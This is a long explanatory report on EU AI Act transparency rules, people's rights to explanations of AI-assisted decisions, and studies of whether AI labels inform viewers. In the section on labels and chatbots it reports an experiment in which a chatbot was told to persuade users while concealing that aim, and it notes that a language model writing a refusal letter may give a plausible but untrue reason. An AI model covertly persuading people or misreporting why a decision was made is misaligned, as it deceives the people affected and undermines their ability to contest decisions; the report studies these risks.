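Providers need not mark content to which AI has made only standard edits or minor changes, such as correcting grammar, reducing noise or blurring faces. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the final guidelines added translations to this group. Providers must mark summaries, and also photographs from which AI has removed a person in a way that changes the meaning. The aid-scoring company could therefore leave a translated letter unmarked but would have to mark an AI-written summary of the letter, if the summary is long enough.

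Source code is outside the duty. So are some technical documents that stay within a business, provided that safeguards keep outsiders from using them.

### Who has signed

The European Commission (2026) counted 266 signatories on 18 November. Of these, 103 had signed the provider section and 219 the deployer section, so 56 had signed both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the provider section. Signatories of the deployer section include Lufthansa, Getty Images and the National Bank of Romania.

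Signing the Code gives authorities a specific list of measures to check, and they can treat a signatory's efforts as a reason to reduce a fine, but signing does not prove compliance. A company that hasn't signed may use other methods, but the Commission expects it to compare them with the Code and to answer more requests for information.

### Deepfakes

Article 3 defines a deepfake as AI-generated or altered image, audio or video content that resembles "existing" people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission interprets "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic video of an invented politician can be a deepfake, but one of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not. This interpretation stretches the ordinary meaning of the word, and a court might not accept it.

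Whether content counts as a deepfake depends on how it would appear to its foreseeable audience, including children and others who are easier to mislead, and not on the deployer's intentions. An advertisement that uses AI to make a product look better than it is counts as a deepfake, but one that shows a real car in front of an AI-generated landscape usually doesn't, as long as the picture doesn't mislead buyers about the car.

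Deployers must use a label that people can see or hear without special software, so the provider's watermark does not satisfy this duty. The Code offers a free EU icon consisting of the letters "AI", with versions that add "generated" or "modified". For audio, it requires a short spoken notice at the start or another sound that the deployer has taught its audience to recognise.

The rules are lighter for evidently creative, satirical or fictional works, so a film with a digitally younger actor can carry its notice in the credits or accompanying material. If a work both informs and entertains, the full rules apply. Individuals who post deepfakes for purely personal reasons do not have to label them, though the app they use must still mark the file. Labelling a deepfake does not make it legal if it breaks other laws, such as those on fraud or intimate images.

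### Text under editorial control

The duty to label text covers only published text that informs the public on a matter of public interest. It would cover an AI-written page on the city's website about new rules for social aid, but not a refusal letter, because the city sends that to one person.

The deployer can leave out the label if people have reviewed the text or kept it under editorial control, and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission requires reviewers to have relevant knowledge, examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check the facts. A spelling check, a quick approval or a review by a second AI system is not enough. If AI makes a substantive change after an editor has signed off, the exemption no longer applies.

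An editor who approves 60 AI-written articles in an hour can't check most of their factual claims, so the website would have to label the articles. If the editor instead spent an hour checking one article, the website could publish it without telling readers that AI wrote it. The exemption makes sense if readers mainly need someone to answer for a text's accuracy, but less sense if they have an interest in knowing how it was written.

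Under the Code, media organisations can rely on their existing editorial procedures. Other signatories need a policy that names who is responsible and describes the staff and procedures for review. Neither group has to document the review of each article. This saves newsrooms a lot of paperwork, but an authority may find a sound policy and no evidence that anyone followed it for a particular article.

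The editorial exemption applies only to text. If an editor checks an AI-written article and the realistic AI-generated picture above it, the picture still needs a label.

### One video from model to viewer

A river floods a town at night and nobody films it, so a broadcaster decides to show an AI-generated reconstruction on the evening news.

The company that trains the video model licenses it to app developers. Article 50 applies to AI systems rather than models, so the company does not have to mark anything unless it also offers its own app. The Commission encourages it to build in a watermark that app developers can use, and Article 53 requires it to give them information about the model.

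A second company builds a video app on the model and sells it under its own name. As the provider, it must mark each video and make sure people can detect the mark. It may use the model maker's watermark but remains responsible if that watermark fails. If users give instructions through a chat window, the company must also tell them they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

**The broadcaster.** A producer uses the app to create the flood video. The broadcaster, not the producer, is the deployer, and it must label the video as a deepfake because viewers could mistake it for real footage. The lighter rules for creative works do not apply because the video's purpose is to inform. Some viewers will tune in halfway through, so a notice at the start may not be enough. Under the Code, the label must reappear after interruptions and, where possible, at regular intervals.

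**The viewer.** Someone watching at home records ten seconds of the flood, crops out the label and posts the clip for friends. The viewer doesn't have to label the clip, because this is a personal use. The metadata is gone, but if the watermark has survived, anyone who doubts the clip can check it with the app's detector. Article 50 doesn't require the social media platform to run this check. The Digital Services Act, another EU law, requires the largest platforms to reduce certain risks to society and lists prominent deepfake labels as one possible measure.

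If the broadcaster had instead received the finished video from a production company and only transmitted it, the production company would be the deployer. The broadcaster would then not have to label the video under the AI Act, though media law might require a label. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* advises companies to review their contracts with agencies, journalists and distributors so that whoever decides how to use AI also has to label the result.

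### Different choices in China, South Korea and California

China gives platforms much more to do. Since September 2025, its rules have required both visible labels and hidden metadata for many kinds of AI-generated content. Platforms must check uploaded files for the metadata and add a label if they find it. If the metadata is missing but the platform detects signs of AI, it must label the content as suspected to be AI-generated. In China, the platform would have to check the cropped flood clip, but might still fail to detect signs of AI. The drawback is that platforms must examine far more of what people post and may wrongly label genuine footage.

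South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, puts the duties on companies that offer AI products or services. They must tell users in advance that a service uses generative AI and label its output, with clearer notices for realistic images, sound and video. A broadcaster that only uses someone else's app to make a programme generally counts as a user and does not have to label it. Fines are limited to 30 million won (roughly €18,000), and the government said it would wait at least a year before imposing them.

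California addresses different AI risks in separate laws. Its law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires a notice that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could mistake it for one. Operators must also remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. The three-hour interval is more precise than the Commission's call for periodic reminders. People harmed by a violation of the California law can sue.

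The state's AI Transparency Act, which takes effect on 2 August 2026, covers generative systems with more than a million monthly users. Providers of these systems must embed hidden information in images, video and audio, offer a free detector and let users add a visible label. The law excludes text, which avoids requiring the least reliable kind of watermark but means that articles written by chatbots can go unmarked. From 2027, large platforms must tell users about any provenance data they find in content.

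### Enforcement so far

No authority appears to have announced a fine or other formal decision under Article 50 by early December 2026. Most of the duties have applied for only four months, and older generative systems had until 2 December to start marking their output, so the absence of cases is not evidence that companies comply.

Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to a market surveillance authority. Authorities can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system, generally within 15 working days, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes and* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

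### Objections and replies

Developers' main difficulty is that the law requires marks that current technology can't reliably provide. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) concludes that the technology is "not yet up to the task", and Faegre Drinker singles out text as an unsolved problem. The Commission responds that Article 50 requires only what is technically feasible and takes cost and the state of the art into account. A small company can also use a watermark made by someone else. But neither the guidelines nor the Code sets a maximum error rate, so a provider can't be sure its watermark is good enough until an authority examines it.

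According to Reed Smith, many businesses that publish AI-generated images waited for the final guidelines because earlier drafts defined "deepfake" so broadly. The final text gives more weight to what audiences expect and exempts many routine edits. Advertisers still have to judge case by case whether an improved picture of a product misleads people, and a cautious company may label almost everything.

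Checks on the editorial exemption could let authorities look into how journalists at news publishers work. To limit this risk, the Code accepts existing newsroom procedures and states that the commitment must not affect editorial independence or the protection of sources. A publisher could still object that an AI-generated illustration needs a label even after the same careful review that exempts the article. The likely justification is that a realistic picture can mislead people at a glance and can easily circulate without the article that explains it.

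The strongest complaint on the public's behalf is that the duties end too early. The person who cropped the flood video had no duties, the platform did not have to look for the watermark, and a viewer had to be suspicious enough to use a detector. Extending the duties to private users would burden millions of people who mean no harm and be hard to enforce. Requiring platforms to read marks already in a file, as California plans to do for provenance data from 2027, would be much less intrusive than China's search for unmarked AI content. The Commission only encourages platforms to preserve marks and help people detect AI-generated content.

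## What is a person owed when AI has helped decide about them?

Article 50's notices do little for someone who never uses the system that scores them. Suppose a cleaner applies for social aid on a paper form in April 2028. The welfare office's software, released that January, gives him a score of 43. The office normally refuses applicants who score below 50, and a caseworker signs the refusal.

His rights come mainly from the GDPR and the AI Act. GDPR rights apply against the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Here the city is both controller and deployer.

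| Right | Who can use it | Against whom | From | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of automated decisions (GDPR Articles 13 and 14) | People subject to solely automated decisions | Controller | May 2018 | The person already has the information |
| Notice that a high-risk system is in use (AI Act Article 26(11)) | People about whom a listed system makes or helps make decisions | Deployer | December 2027 | Separate rules for law enforcement |
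| Notice at work (AI Act Article 26(7)) | Workers and their representatives | Employer | December 2027 | No specific ones |
| Information about the logic involved (GDPR Article 15) | People subject to solely automated decisions | Controller | May 2018 | Trade secrets and other people's data, weighed case by case |
| Explanation of a decision (AI Act Article 86) | People significantly affected by a decision who consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | Deployer | Unclear, probably December 2027 | Critical infrastructure, legal restrictions, overlap with other EU law |
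| Human intervention and a chance to contest (GDPR Article 22(3)) | People subject to solely automated decisions that rely on a contract or consent | Controller | May 2018 | If a law authorises the decision, that law sets the safeguards |

The AI Act dates are for newly released systems. With older software, the cleaner might have to wait until August 2030.

### Before the decision

When the cleaner hands in his form, the city must tell him what it will do with his data. If the software decides alone, the city must also tell him so, and give him meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. If the city gets his tax records from another authority, it generally has up to a month to give him this information about them. If a caseworker genuinely makes the decision, the GDPR does not clearly require the city to mention the score.

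Article 26(11) of the AI Act fills that gap, because it also covers systems that only assist with a decision. The Act's recitals add that the notice should state the system's purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation. But the article doesn't specify when the city must give the notice. The application form is a better place for it than the refusal letter, which might satisfy the wording but would come too late for the cleaner to check his documents before the system scores them.

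Article 26(7) is stricter about timing. An employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. If the welfare office bought software to evaluate its caseworkers' performance, it would have to tell them before using it, though the article does not require their consent. Job applicants are not yet workers, so they rely on Article 26(11). Platform workers have additional rights under the Platform Work Directive.

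### What counts as an explanation

If the refusal was solely automated, the cleaner can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15 of the GDPR. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is the leading judgment on what that phrase means.

A mobile phone operator refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. The agency sent her a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The score suggested that her credit was very good, which did not fit the refusal.

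In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had not explained enough. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, concluded that the agency had already done its duty, so CK sued again. An expert appointed by the second court said CK needed the data used about her, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also have to list scores it had produced by the same method over a year.

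The Court of Justice confirmed that people have a right to an explanation, but it did not adopt the expert's list. The controller must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The controller must explain the system even when it is complicated. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result.

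They reasoned that the right exists because people can't effectively give their point of view or contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. A separate right, to see one's personal data, lets people check whether the underlying data is correct.

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The court held that a controller who claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

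This prevents a company from deciding alone what to keep secret, but a person may have to complain or sue before anyone independent examines the withheld information. CK's dispute was over a €10 phone contract, and the judgment in her case came more than five years after the first court had ruled in her favour.

### How courts have applied the judgment

Later rulings have disagreed about who gets an explanation and how much detail it needs. On 4 April 2025, LG München II (2025), a regional court in Bavaria, dismissed a claim about a credit score. It held that the right to information about the logic arises only when there is an automated decision under Article 22, and it accepted that the agency could keep its algorithm secret. On 29 April, another Bavarian court, LG Bayreuth (2025), required an agency to explain which data affected a score, how, and with what weight, and held that trade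 secrecy did not defeat the claim. It also accepted that a person left feeling powerless by an opaque system could be entitled to compensation.

The Administrative Court of Wiesbaden was similarly demanding in November 2025. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave someone a score of 85.96% without explaining the specific factors and weights behind it, and that the person's loan application later failed. The court found SCHUFA's generic explanation inadequate and required the data protection authority to make SCHUFA provide a proper one.

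A company can also fail in its duties to a person before that person asks it anything. In September 2025, the privacy group noyb (2025) published a regulator's ruling on a company's automated risk score. The regulator found that the company had unlawfully subjected someone to an automated decision, had not told them about it in advance, and had not properly answered their later request.

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court held in June 2026 that general economic statistics used in a score are not, by themselves, personal data, according to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*. An applicant could therefore see the income recorded for him but might not get the regional unemployment rate that the software also used. The distinction makes sense for access to data, but an agency may still have to explain that it used such figures and how they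 affected the score.

### When a caseworker made the decision

If the caseworker studied the cleaner's file properly, the refusal is not solely automated, and the cleaner's GDPR right to an explanation becomes doubtful. Article 86 of the AI Act is most useful here. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* shows that it applies when a deployer makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a listed high-risk system, even if a person was fully involved. The city must give the cleaner clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

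The refusal must have legal or similarly significant effects, which losing aid clearly does. Under the article, the cleaner only has to consider that the refusal harmed his fundamental rights, not prove it. He must ask the city, not the software company.

Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act* lists three exceptions to the right in Article 86. The right does not cover safety systems for critical infrastructure such as road traffic, water and electricity, EU or national law can restrict it, and it does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. A contribution published by the research programme AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may therefore add little in practice to the GDPR. That is true of fully automated refusals, but many public bodies keep a caseworker involved, and their applicants have more to gain from the new right.

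The start date of Article 86 is uncertain. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, gave it as 2 August 2026. The amendment that the European Union adopted in July 2026 did not expressly postpone Article 86, but it postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk and largely exempts systems released before those rules apply. The better reading is probably that nobody can use Article 86 until the high-risk rules apply, but no court has settled this.

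Article 86 also sets no deadline for an answer. BEUC, Europe's main consumer organisation, asks in its position paper *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) for guidelines that would encourage deployers to explain decisions without waiting for a request. It wants deployers that refuse to explain to give their reasons within a short, fixed period. It also wants explanations to reveal possible breaches of the Act, such as a lack of effective human oversight. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (June 2026) reported that the Commission and the EDPB were preparing joint guidelines on how the Act and the GDPR fit together, with a final version possible by the end of the year.

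### Getting someone to reconsider

An explanation does not restore the cleaner's aid. The GDPR gives people a right to human intervention when an automated decision relies on a contract or consent, as a bank's refusal of a loan might. A public authority usually relies on legislation instead, so the safeguards depend on that legislation. It must protect applicants suitably, but it need not give them exactly the same rights as the bank's customer. The AI Act adds no general right to a new decision.

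BEUC proposes that people first ask for an explanation, then complain to the market surveillance authority if the explanation suggests that the deployer broke the AI Act. A complaint could improve oversight in the welfare office, but the cleaner still needs the ordinary appeal because the authority's job is to enforce the Act, not to award social aid.

He shouldn't wait for the explanation before appealing. The GDPR gives the city a month to answer his request, and two more months if the request is complex. If he has 30 days to appeal, the explanation could arrive two months too late. Including it in the refusal letter would avoid this.

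### Reasons for refused credit in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals since long before current AI systems. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must generally notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The notice must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach the required score or did not meet the lender's internal standards is not enough.

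The duty applies whether a loan officer or software made the decision, so it doesn't depend on how much attention the loan officer paid. It also applies even if the applicant doesn't know that the lender used AI. If the lender relied on a credit report, another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and tell the applicant how to get a free copy and dispute errors.

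The reasons given can still lack detail. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short, and need not explain what would have changed the result. These rules cover credit, not applications for social aid. In a similar notice, the welfare office might write "unable to verify income", which would at least point the cleaner towards his payslips.

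### One refusal, explained twice

The city could send the cleaner this explanation:

> We have refused your application for social aid. To help assess it, we used an AI system that compares applicants' income, household and housing details with public records. The system combines many factors to estimate how likely an applicant is to be eligible. Your result was below the level we normally require. A caseworker considered the result and your file before making the decision. You may appeal within 30 days.

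The letter is easy to read, describes the system's role and appears to give the main elements of the decision, so it might pass a checklist for Article 86. But the city could send the same letter to every refused applicant, and it contains nothing the cleaner could dispute. A court that followed the reasoning in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* would probably reject it.

A useful letter would explain what happened in his case:

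> We have refused your application because we calculated your average income for January to March as €1,950 a month, and the limit for your household is €1,800. We had your payslips for January (€1,610) and February (€1,640), but not for March, so our software used €2,600, your average monthly income in your 2026 tax return. The software gave you a score of 43 out of 100, and we normally refuse applications below 50. A caseworker read your file and agreed with the result, but did not ask you for the missing payslip. If you earned €2,150 or less in March, your average is within the limit. With a March payslip for €1,650, your score would have been 58. Your rent and the size of your household did not lower your score. If you send us the payslip by 30 May, a different caseworker will decide again. You can also appeal by that date, even without the payslip.

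The cleaner had a second job in 2026 and has since lost it, so he can see at once why €2,600 is wrong. He also learns that the caseworker overlooked an obvious question, which the city may be reluctant to admit. The city can write this letter only if the software records that it filled in a missing figure and where the figure came from.

### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

A clear explanation may not match how the software reached its result. If a system adds up points, the office can see how many points a missing payslip took off. But a complex model may combine hundreds of inputs, and tools that explain its output afterwards often rely on a simpler approximation of it. If a language model writes the letter, it may give a plausible reason that did not affect the score.

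Even an accurate reason can be selective. Suppose the model subtracts 15 points only when both a payslip is missing and the applicant has recently lost a job. Changing either fact would have raised the cleaner's score from 43 to 58, so the office could truthfully give either as the reason. It will probably choose the payslip. The cleaner would then never learn that someone with a steady job and the same missing payslip would have passed.

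One reply is that a refused applicant mainly needs grounds to contest the decision, and the cleaner can send in his payslip without understanding the model. An expert can test the letter's claim about the payslip by adding the document, running the same version of the model again and checking whether the score rises to 58. The expert doesn't need to know how the model works, but this test is possible only if the company has kept the version that scored him.

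This reply is convincing when a fact is wrong or missing, but weaker when the problem is discrimination, because one person's letter can't show how the system treats people who lose their jobs compared with everyone else. An authority would need error rates or many applicants' records to find that out.

An explanation must also be true, even if a false one would be useful, because the Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied". It held that Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain any difference between the favourable result it sent CK and the one that led to her refusal. That contradiction gave CK reason to be suspicious. If she had been given a false reason that fitted the refusal, she would probably have needed an authority or court with access to the system to discover that it was false.

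## Do notices and labels inform the people who see them?

A detailed refusal letter doesn't help someone who throws it away unread. A disclosure can fail at five steps: the organisation doesn't give it, people don't notice it, they misunderstand it, they don't believe it, or they can't use what they learn. If each step worked for 80% of the people who reached it, the disclosure would work for only about a third of people overall. Most of the evidence concerns labels on online content and notices from chatbots.

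### Labels that never appear

Social media platforms often fail to label AI content even when the tool that made it has marked the file. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, tested this in September 2026 with 17 realistic images and videos from ten AI tools. A day after the researchers posted them, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%), although 15 of the 17 files carried machine-readable marks. Instagram labelled 14 of its 17 uploads, TikTok 10 and X 7. YouTube, which received only videos, labelled 5 of 8.

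Platforms seem to be improving. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reported in March 2026 that Instagram had labelled 15 of 105 images made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. In the September test, Instagram labelled all five files made with those companies' tools.

Platforms labelled AI content less often in ordinary posts than in test uploads. Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined 400 posts found by searching for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump". Only 14 of the 43 deepfakes they identified had a platform label. With so few deepfakes, the true rate could be anywhere from about a fifth to almost half. The researchers counted only content with clear signs of manipulation, so they may have missed the most convincing deepfakes. Labels were more common on posts found through words such as "madewithai", but the people who posted these had often already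 said they used AI.

### Labels that people overlook

Instagram displayed only 60% of its labels directly on the post, and YouTube 82%. Viewers had to open the post's description to find the rest.

People notice prominent labels. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw an AI label before the conversation and a banner throughout it, and 97.8% of them remembered the label. But 29.5% of the people who had seen no label also said they remembered one, so recall questions can overstate how many people notice.

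Less prominent labels are less effective. Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads* reports that a New York University team tested AI disclaimers on political ads in 2024, when 20 American states had rules on them. Brennen, one of the researchers, said in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024) that many viewers hadn't noticed the labels.

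Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, recorded the eye movements and brain activity of 30 people looking at real and AI-generated faces. People looked at labelled faces more often but more briefly each time, and for no longer overall, so the label competed with the face for attention. A busy feed has far more distractions than a laboratory screen showing a single face, so the study can't show how often people notice labels in daily life.

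Some people are unlikely to see a label at all. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) cites interviews in which visually impaired people struggled with visual AI labels, particularly because the labels were poorly or inconsistently designed.

### Labels that people misread

An "AI-generated" label describes how content was made, but many readers use it to judge whether the content is true. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that a representative sample of UK adults rated an article as less accurate when it carried the label. An earlier experiment by Altay and Gilardi found that the label also lowered the perceived accuracy of news headlines, both true and false, because readers assumed that AI had written the whole story.

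Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested whether labels help people separate true claims from false ones. They showed news posts with pictures to 1,354 people in the EU and the United States. Some saw no labels, and others saw labels on all or most of the AI-generated pictures.

| Post | How labels changed the share of correct judgments |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI-generated picture | Rose |
| True claim, AI-generated picture | Fell |
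| False claim, human-made picture | Fell |
| True claim, human-made picture | No clear change |

People recognised false claims with AI-generated pictures slightly more often when the pictures were labelled (84.9% of the time) than when they were not (82.1%). Overall, however, labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Their average sensitivity (d′), the measure used earlier for overseers, was 0.41 with labels and 0.47 without. That difference was barely statistically significant, and it does not support the hope that labels make people think harder about every post.

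Labelling some content can make the rest look more trustworthy, as the fall for false claims with human-made pictures shows. Someone who posts a genuine photograph of an old flood and claims the flood happened yesterday may benefit from the labels on other people's posts. Research on fact-checking warnings found a similar effect, which persisted even after researchers explained to participants how the labelling worked.

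One solution, which Mitrevska and colleagues favour, is to label human-made content too. People could then learn to treat the origin of unlabelled content as unknown. But a fraudster could put a "made by a human" label on a deepfake, so the label would have to be based on something software can verify, such as a camera's signed metadata.

### Warnings that people believe and still ignore

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, ran three experiments with 673 people in total. In the first two, participants watched a video of a fictional official admitting to a bribe. In the second, 86.5% of those who saw the deepfake without a warning judged him guilty because of it. Among those warned beforehand that this particular video was a deepfake, 47.1% still did. The figure was 10.4% in a control group that saw a version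 with the confession obscured.

Disbelief in the warning explains only part of the video's influence. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who received the warning accepted that the video was fake, yet 28 of those 52 still relied on it to conclude that the official was guilty. However, the official was fictional and participants had little other information, so some may have treated the confession as part of the story. Viewers who know a real politician's record might discount a deepfake of that politician more fully.

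Many of the people who recognised the fake said they relied more on visual defects in the video than on the warning. As deepfakes improve, viewers will no longer have those defects to confirm that a video is fake.

The same warning on a genuine video also cut the share of viewers who judged the official guilty, from 89.7% to 65.8%. A corrupt politician could therefore benefit if a real video were falsely labeled a deepfake.

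### When knowing that it is AI doesn't help

The chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment had instructions to persuade people with facts and evidence and to hide that goal. It moved people's support for a policy by an average of 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without an AI label and 13.1 points with one, which is practically the same. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its purpose. Their support moved by only 6.3 points.

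The AI label failed mainly because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of participants in every group, including those who saw no label, knew they had talked to an AI. The label would be more useful to the landlord who receives an email from the welfare office's agent and has no reason to suspect a machine wrote it.

Written messages show the same pattern. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), an experiment with 1,601 Americans, compared AI-written policy messages that were labelled as written by an AI, labelled as written by a human expert, or left unlabelled. The labels made no significant difference to how persuasive the messages were. AI labels reduce belief in pictures more reliably than they make arguments less persuasive. This may be because an argument for paying student athletes is equally good whoever wrote it, while a picture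 of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only if it is a real photograph.

Disclosing a chatbot's purpose looks more promising, but the experiment tested the position, method and concealment together, so it is unclear which mattered most. The effect may also fade as people see more of these notices. A campaign could also write a dishonest notice, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that notices should be binding and open to audit.

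### Do explanations help people contest decisions?

None of these experiments tested whether an explanation helps someone challenge a refusal. The chatbot result gives some indirect support for the cleaner's detailed letter, since people responded differently when they learned what the system was doing, but not when they learned that it was AI. But judging an argument is a different task from finding a wrong income figure and appealing in time.

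The welfare office could test this by giving volunteers an invented application that contains an error. Half would get the general letter and half the detailed one, and the office would count how many in each group find the error and send in the right document. Asking volunteers whether they understood the letter would be a worse test, because the general letter might well score higher. The office should also include some correct refusals, since a letter that prompts everyone to appeal would waste applicants' time.

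### The cost of admitting AI use

People who disclose that they used AI often lose other people's trust. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) summarises 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann with more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their ads disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it. Trust still fell when the disclosure added that a human had reviewed the work or that AI had only proofread it. Luo and colleagues found in 2019 that telling customers early in a conversation that they were talking to a chatbot reduced sales.

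Some of this loss of trust may be deserved. A student who learns that software graded an essay has a reason to ask how carefully the professor checked it. But people who used AI well are also trusted less, and the loss of trust gives everyone who uses AI a motive not to disclose it.

Trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use than when the user disclosed it, so staying silent is risky. Suppose a designer would lose 20% of a client's trust by disclosing and 30% by being found out. The designer would lose less trust on average by staying silent unless the chance of exposure is above two-thirds. Reliable detection is rare enough that the designer will often take the risk.

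Requiring everyone to disclose AI use removes part of this incentive. Designers who comply no longer lose clients to rivals who use AI and lawfully keep quiet about it. They still lose some to designers who don't use AI, but those clients are choosing with accurate information. The requirement doesn't remove the penalty for disclosing, since *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) notes that trust fell in Schilke and Reimann's experiments whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. Companies that ignore the law also keep their advantage until someone catches them.

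Those who must give a notice also have a motive to make it easy to miss. *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*, in Campaigns & Elections, describes a study in which many viewers missed disclaimers in small type, and trust fell when the type was larger. Advertisers who are free to choose the size will choose small type. A law therefore has to regulate a notice's prominence as well as its wording, and authorities have to check that prominence.

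The penalty may not be universal. The research company MediaScience tested four kinds of AI label on video ads with 900 Americans and found no significant harm to brand choice, memory of the ad or how much people liked it, according to EMARKETER's *AI in ads isn’t the problem for most consumers*. If the company split its participants evenly between the four labels and an unlabelled ad, each group had only about 180 people, too few to rule out a small harm. People may also care less about whether AI made an ad than about whether it graded their essay.

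### Which wording, placement and timing work best

Labels on misleading images work best when they state both how the image was made and why it is a problem. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI-generated images. In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, and "manipulated" reduced it by 0.27. In the second, a label stating that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34. Labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people intended to share the post.

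The stronger wording requires someone to judge that the content misleads, which a platform can't do automatically for millions of posts. It would also be unfair to someone who posts a harmless AI-generated landscape. A broadcaster that reconstructs a flood can simply add "No footage of this event exists" to the AI label.

Warnings should also identify the specific item they apply to. Clark and Lewandowsky found that a general reminder that deepfakes exist did not convince people that a fake video was fake, but did make them less willing to rely on a genuine one.

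*Human or AI?* (Lockhart and Tessono, 2025) tested several label designs on an imitation Facebook feed with 2,472 Canadian residents. Small labels had no meaningful effect on trust or sharing. Only a full-screen label, which hid the content until the user removed it, significantly reduced exposure. A full-screen label suits a fabricated video of a war, but if platforms also put one over every AI-generated cartoon, people would probably learn to dismiss it without reading it, as developers do with permission requests.

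There is less evidence on timing, but it favours early notices. According to TV Technology's *Study*, the MediaScience study found that a label during the first three seconds of an ad made viewers more aware that the ad was AI-generated. For chatbots, the purpose notice that halved persuasion appeared before the conversation, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not compare it with a later one.

### Labels as evidence for specialists

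Defenders of disclosure can reply that it doesn't need to change most people's behaviour to be useful. If one journalist confirms that a flood video is AI-generated, everyone who reads the article benefits. Researchers can measure how much synthetic content platforms recommend, regulators can check whether companies keep their promises, and a court may need only one reliable record. Rijsbosch and colleagues relied on both labels and hidden marks for their audit.

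This is a good argument for machine-readable marks, but specialists also have trouble using them. In August 2026, Indicator found detectors for only six of 13 companies and fooled all but one of those detectors. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that platforms removed most marks from uploaded files, although Google's and OpenAI's own tools could still detect some. The data that platforms officially provide to researchers also left out AI labels, so the team had to collect them from the posts.

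The argument is weaker for visible labels because they have side effects on ordinary viewers, including misplaced trust in unlabeled content. They can still be useful where people would otherwise be deceived about a picture's origin, but regulators should not count them as protection against persuasion.

Refusal letters can also help specialists, but only if they are detailed. A welfare adviser who sees 30 detailed letters might notice that the software keeps replacing missing payslips with last year's income, even if each applicant thought it was a one-off mistake.
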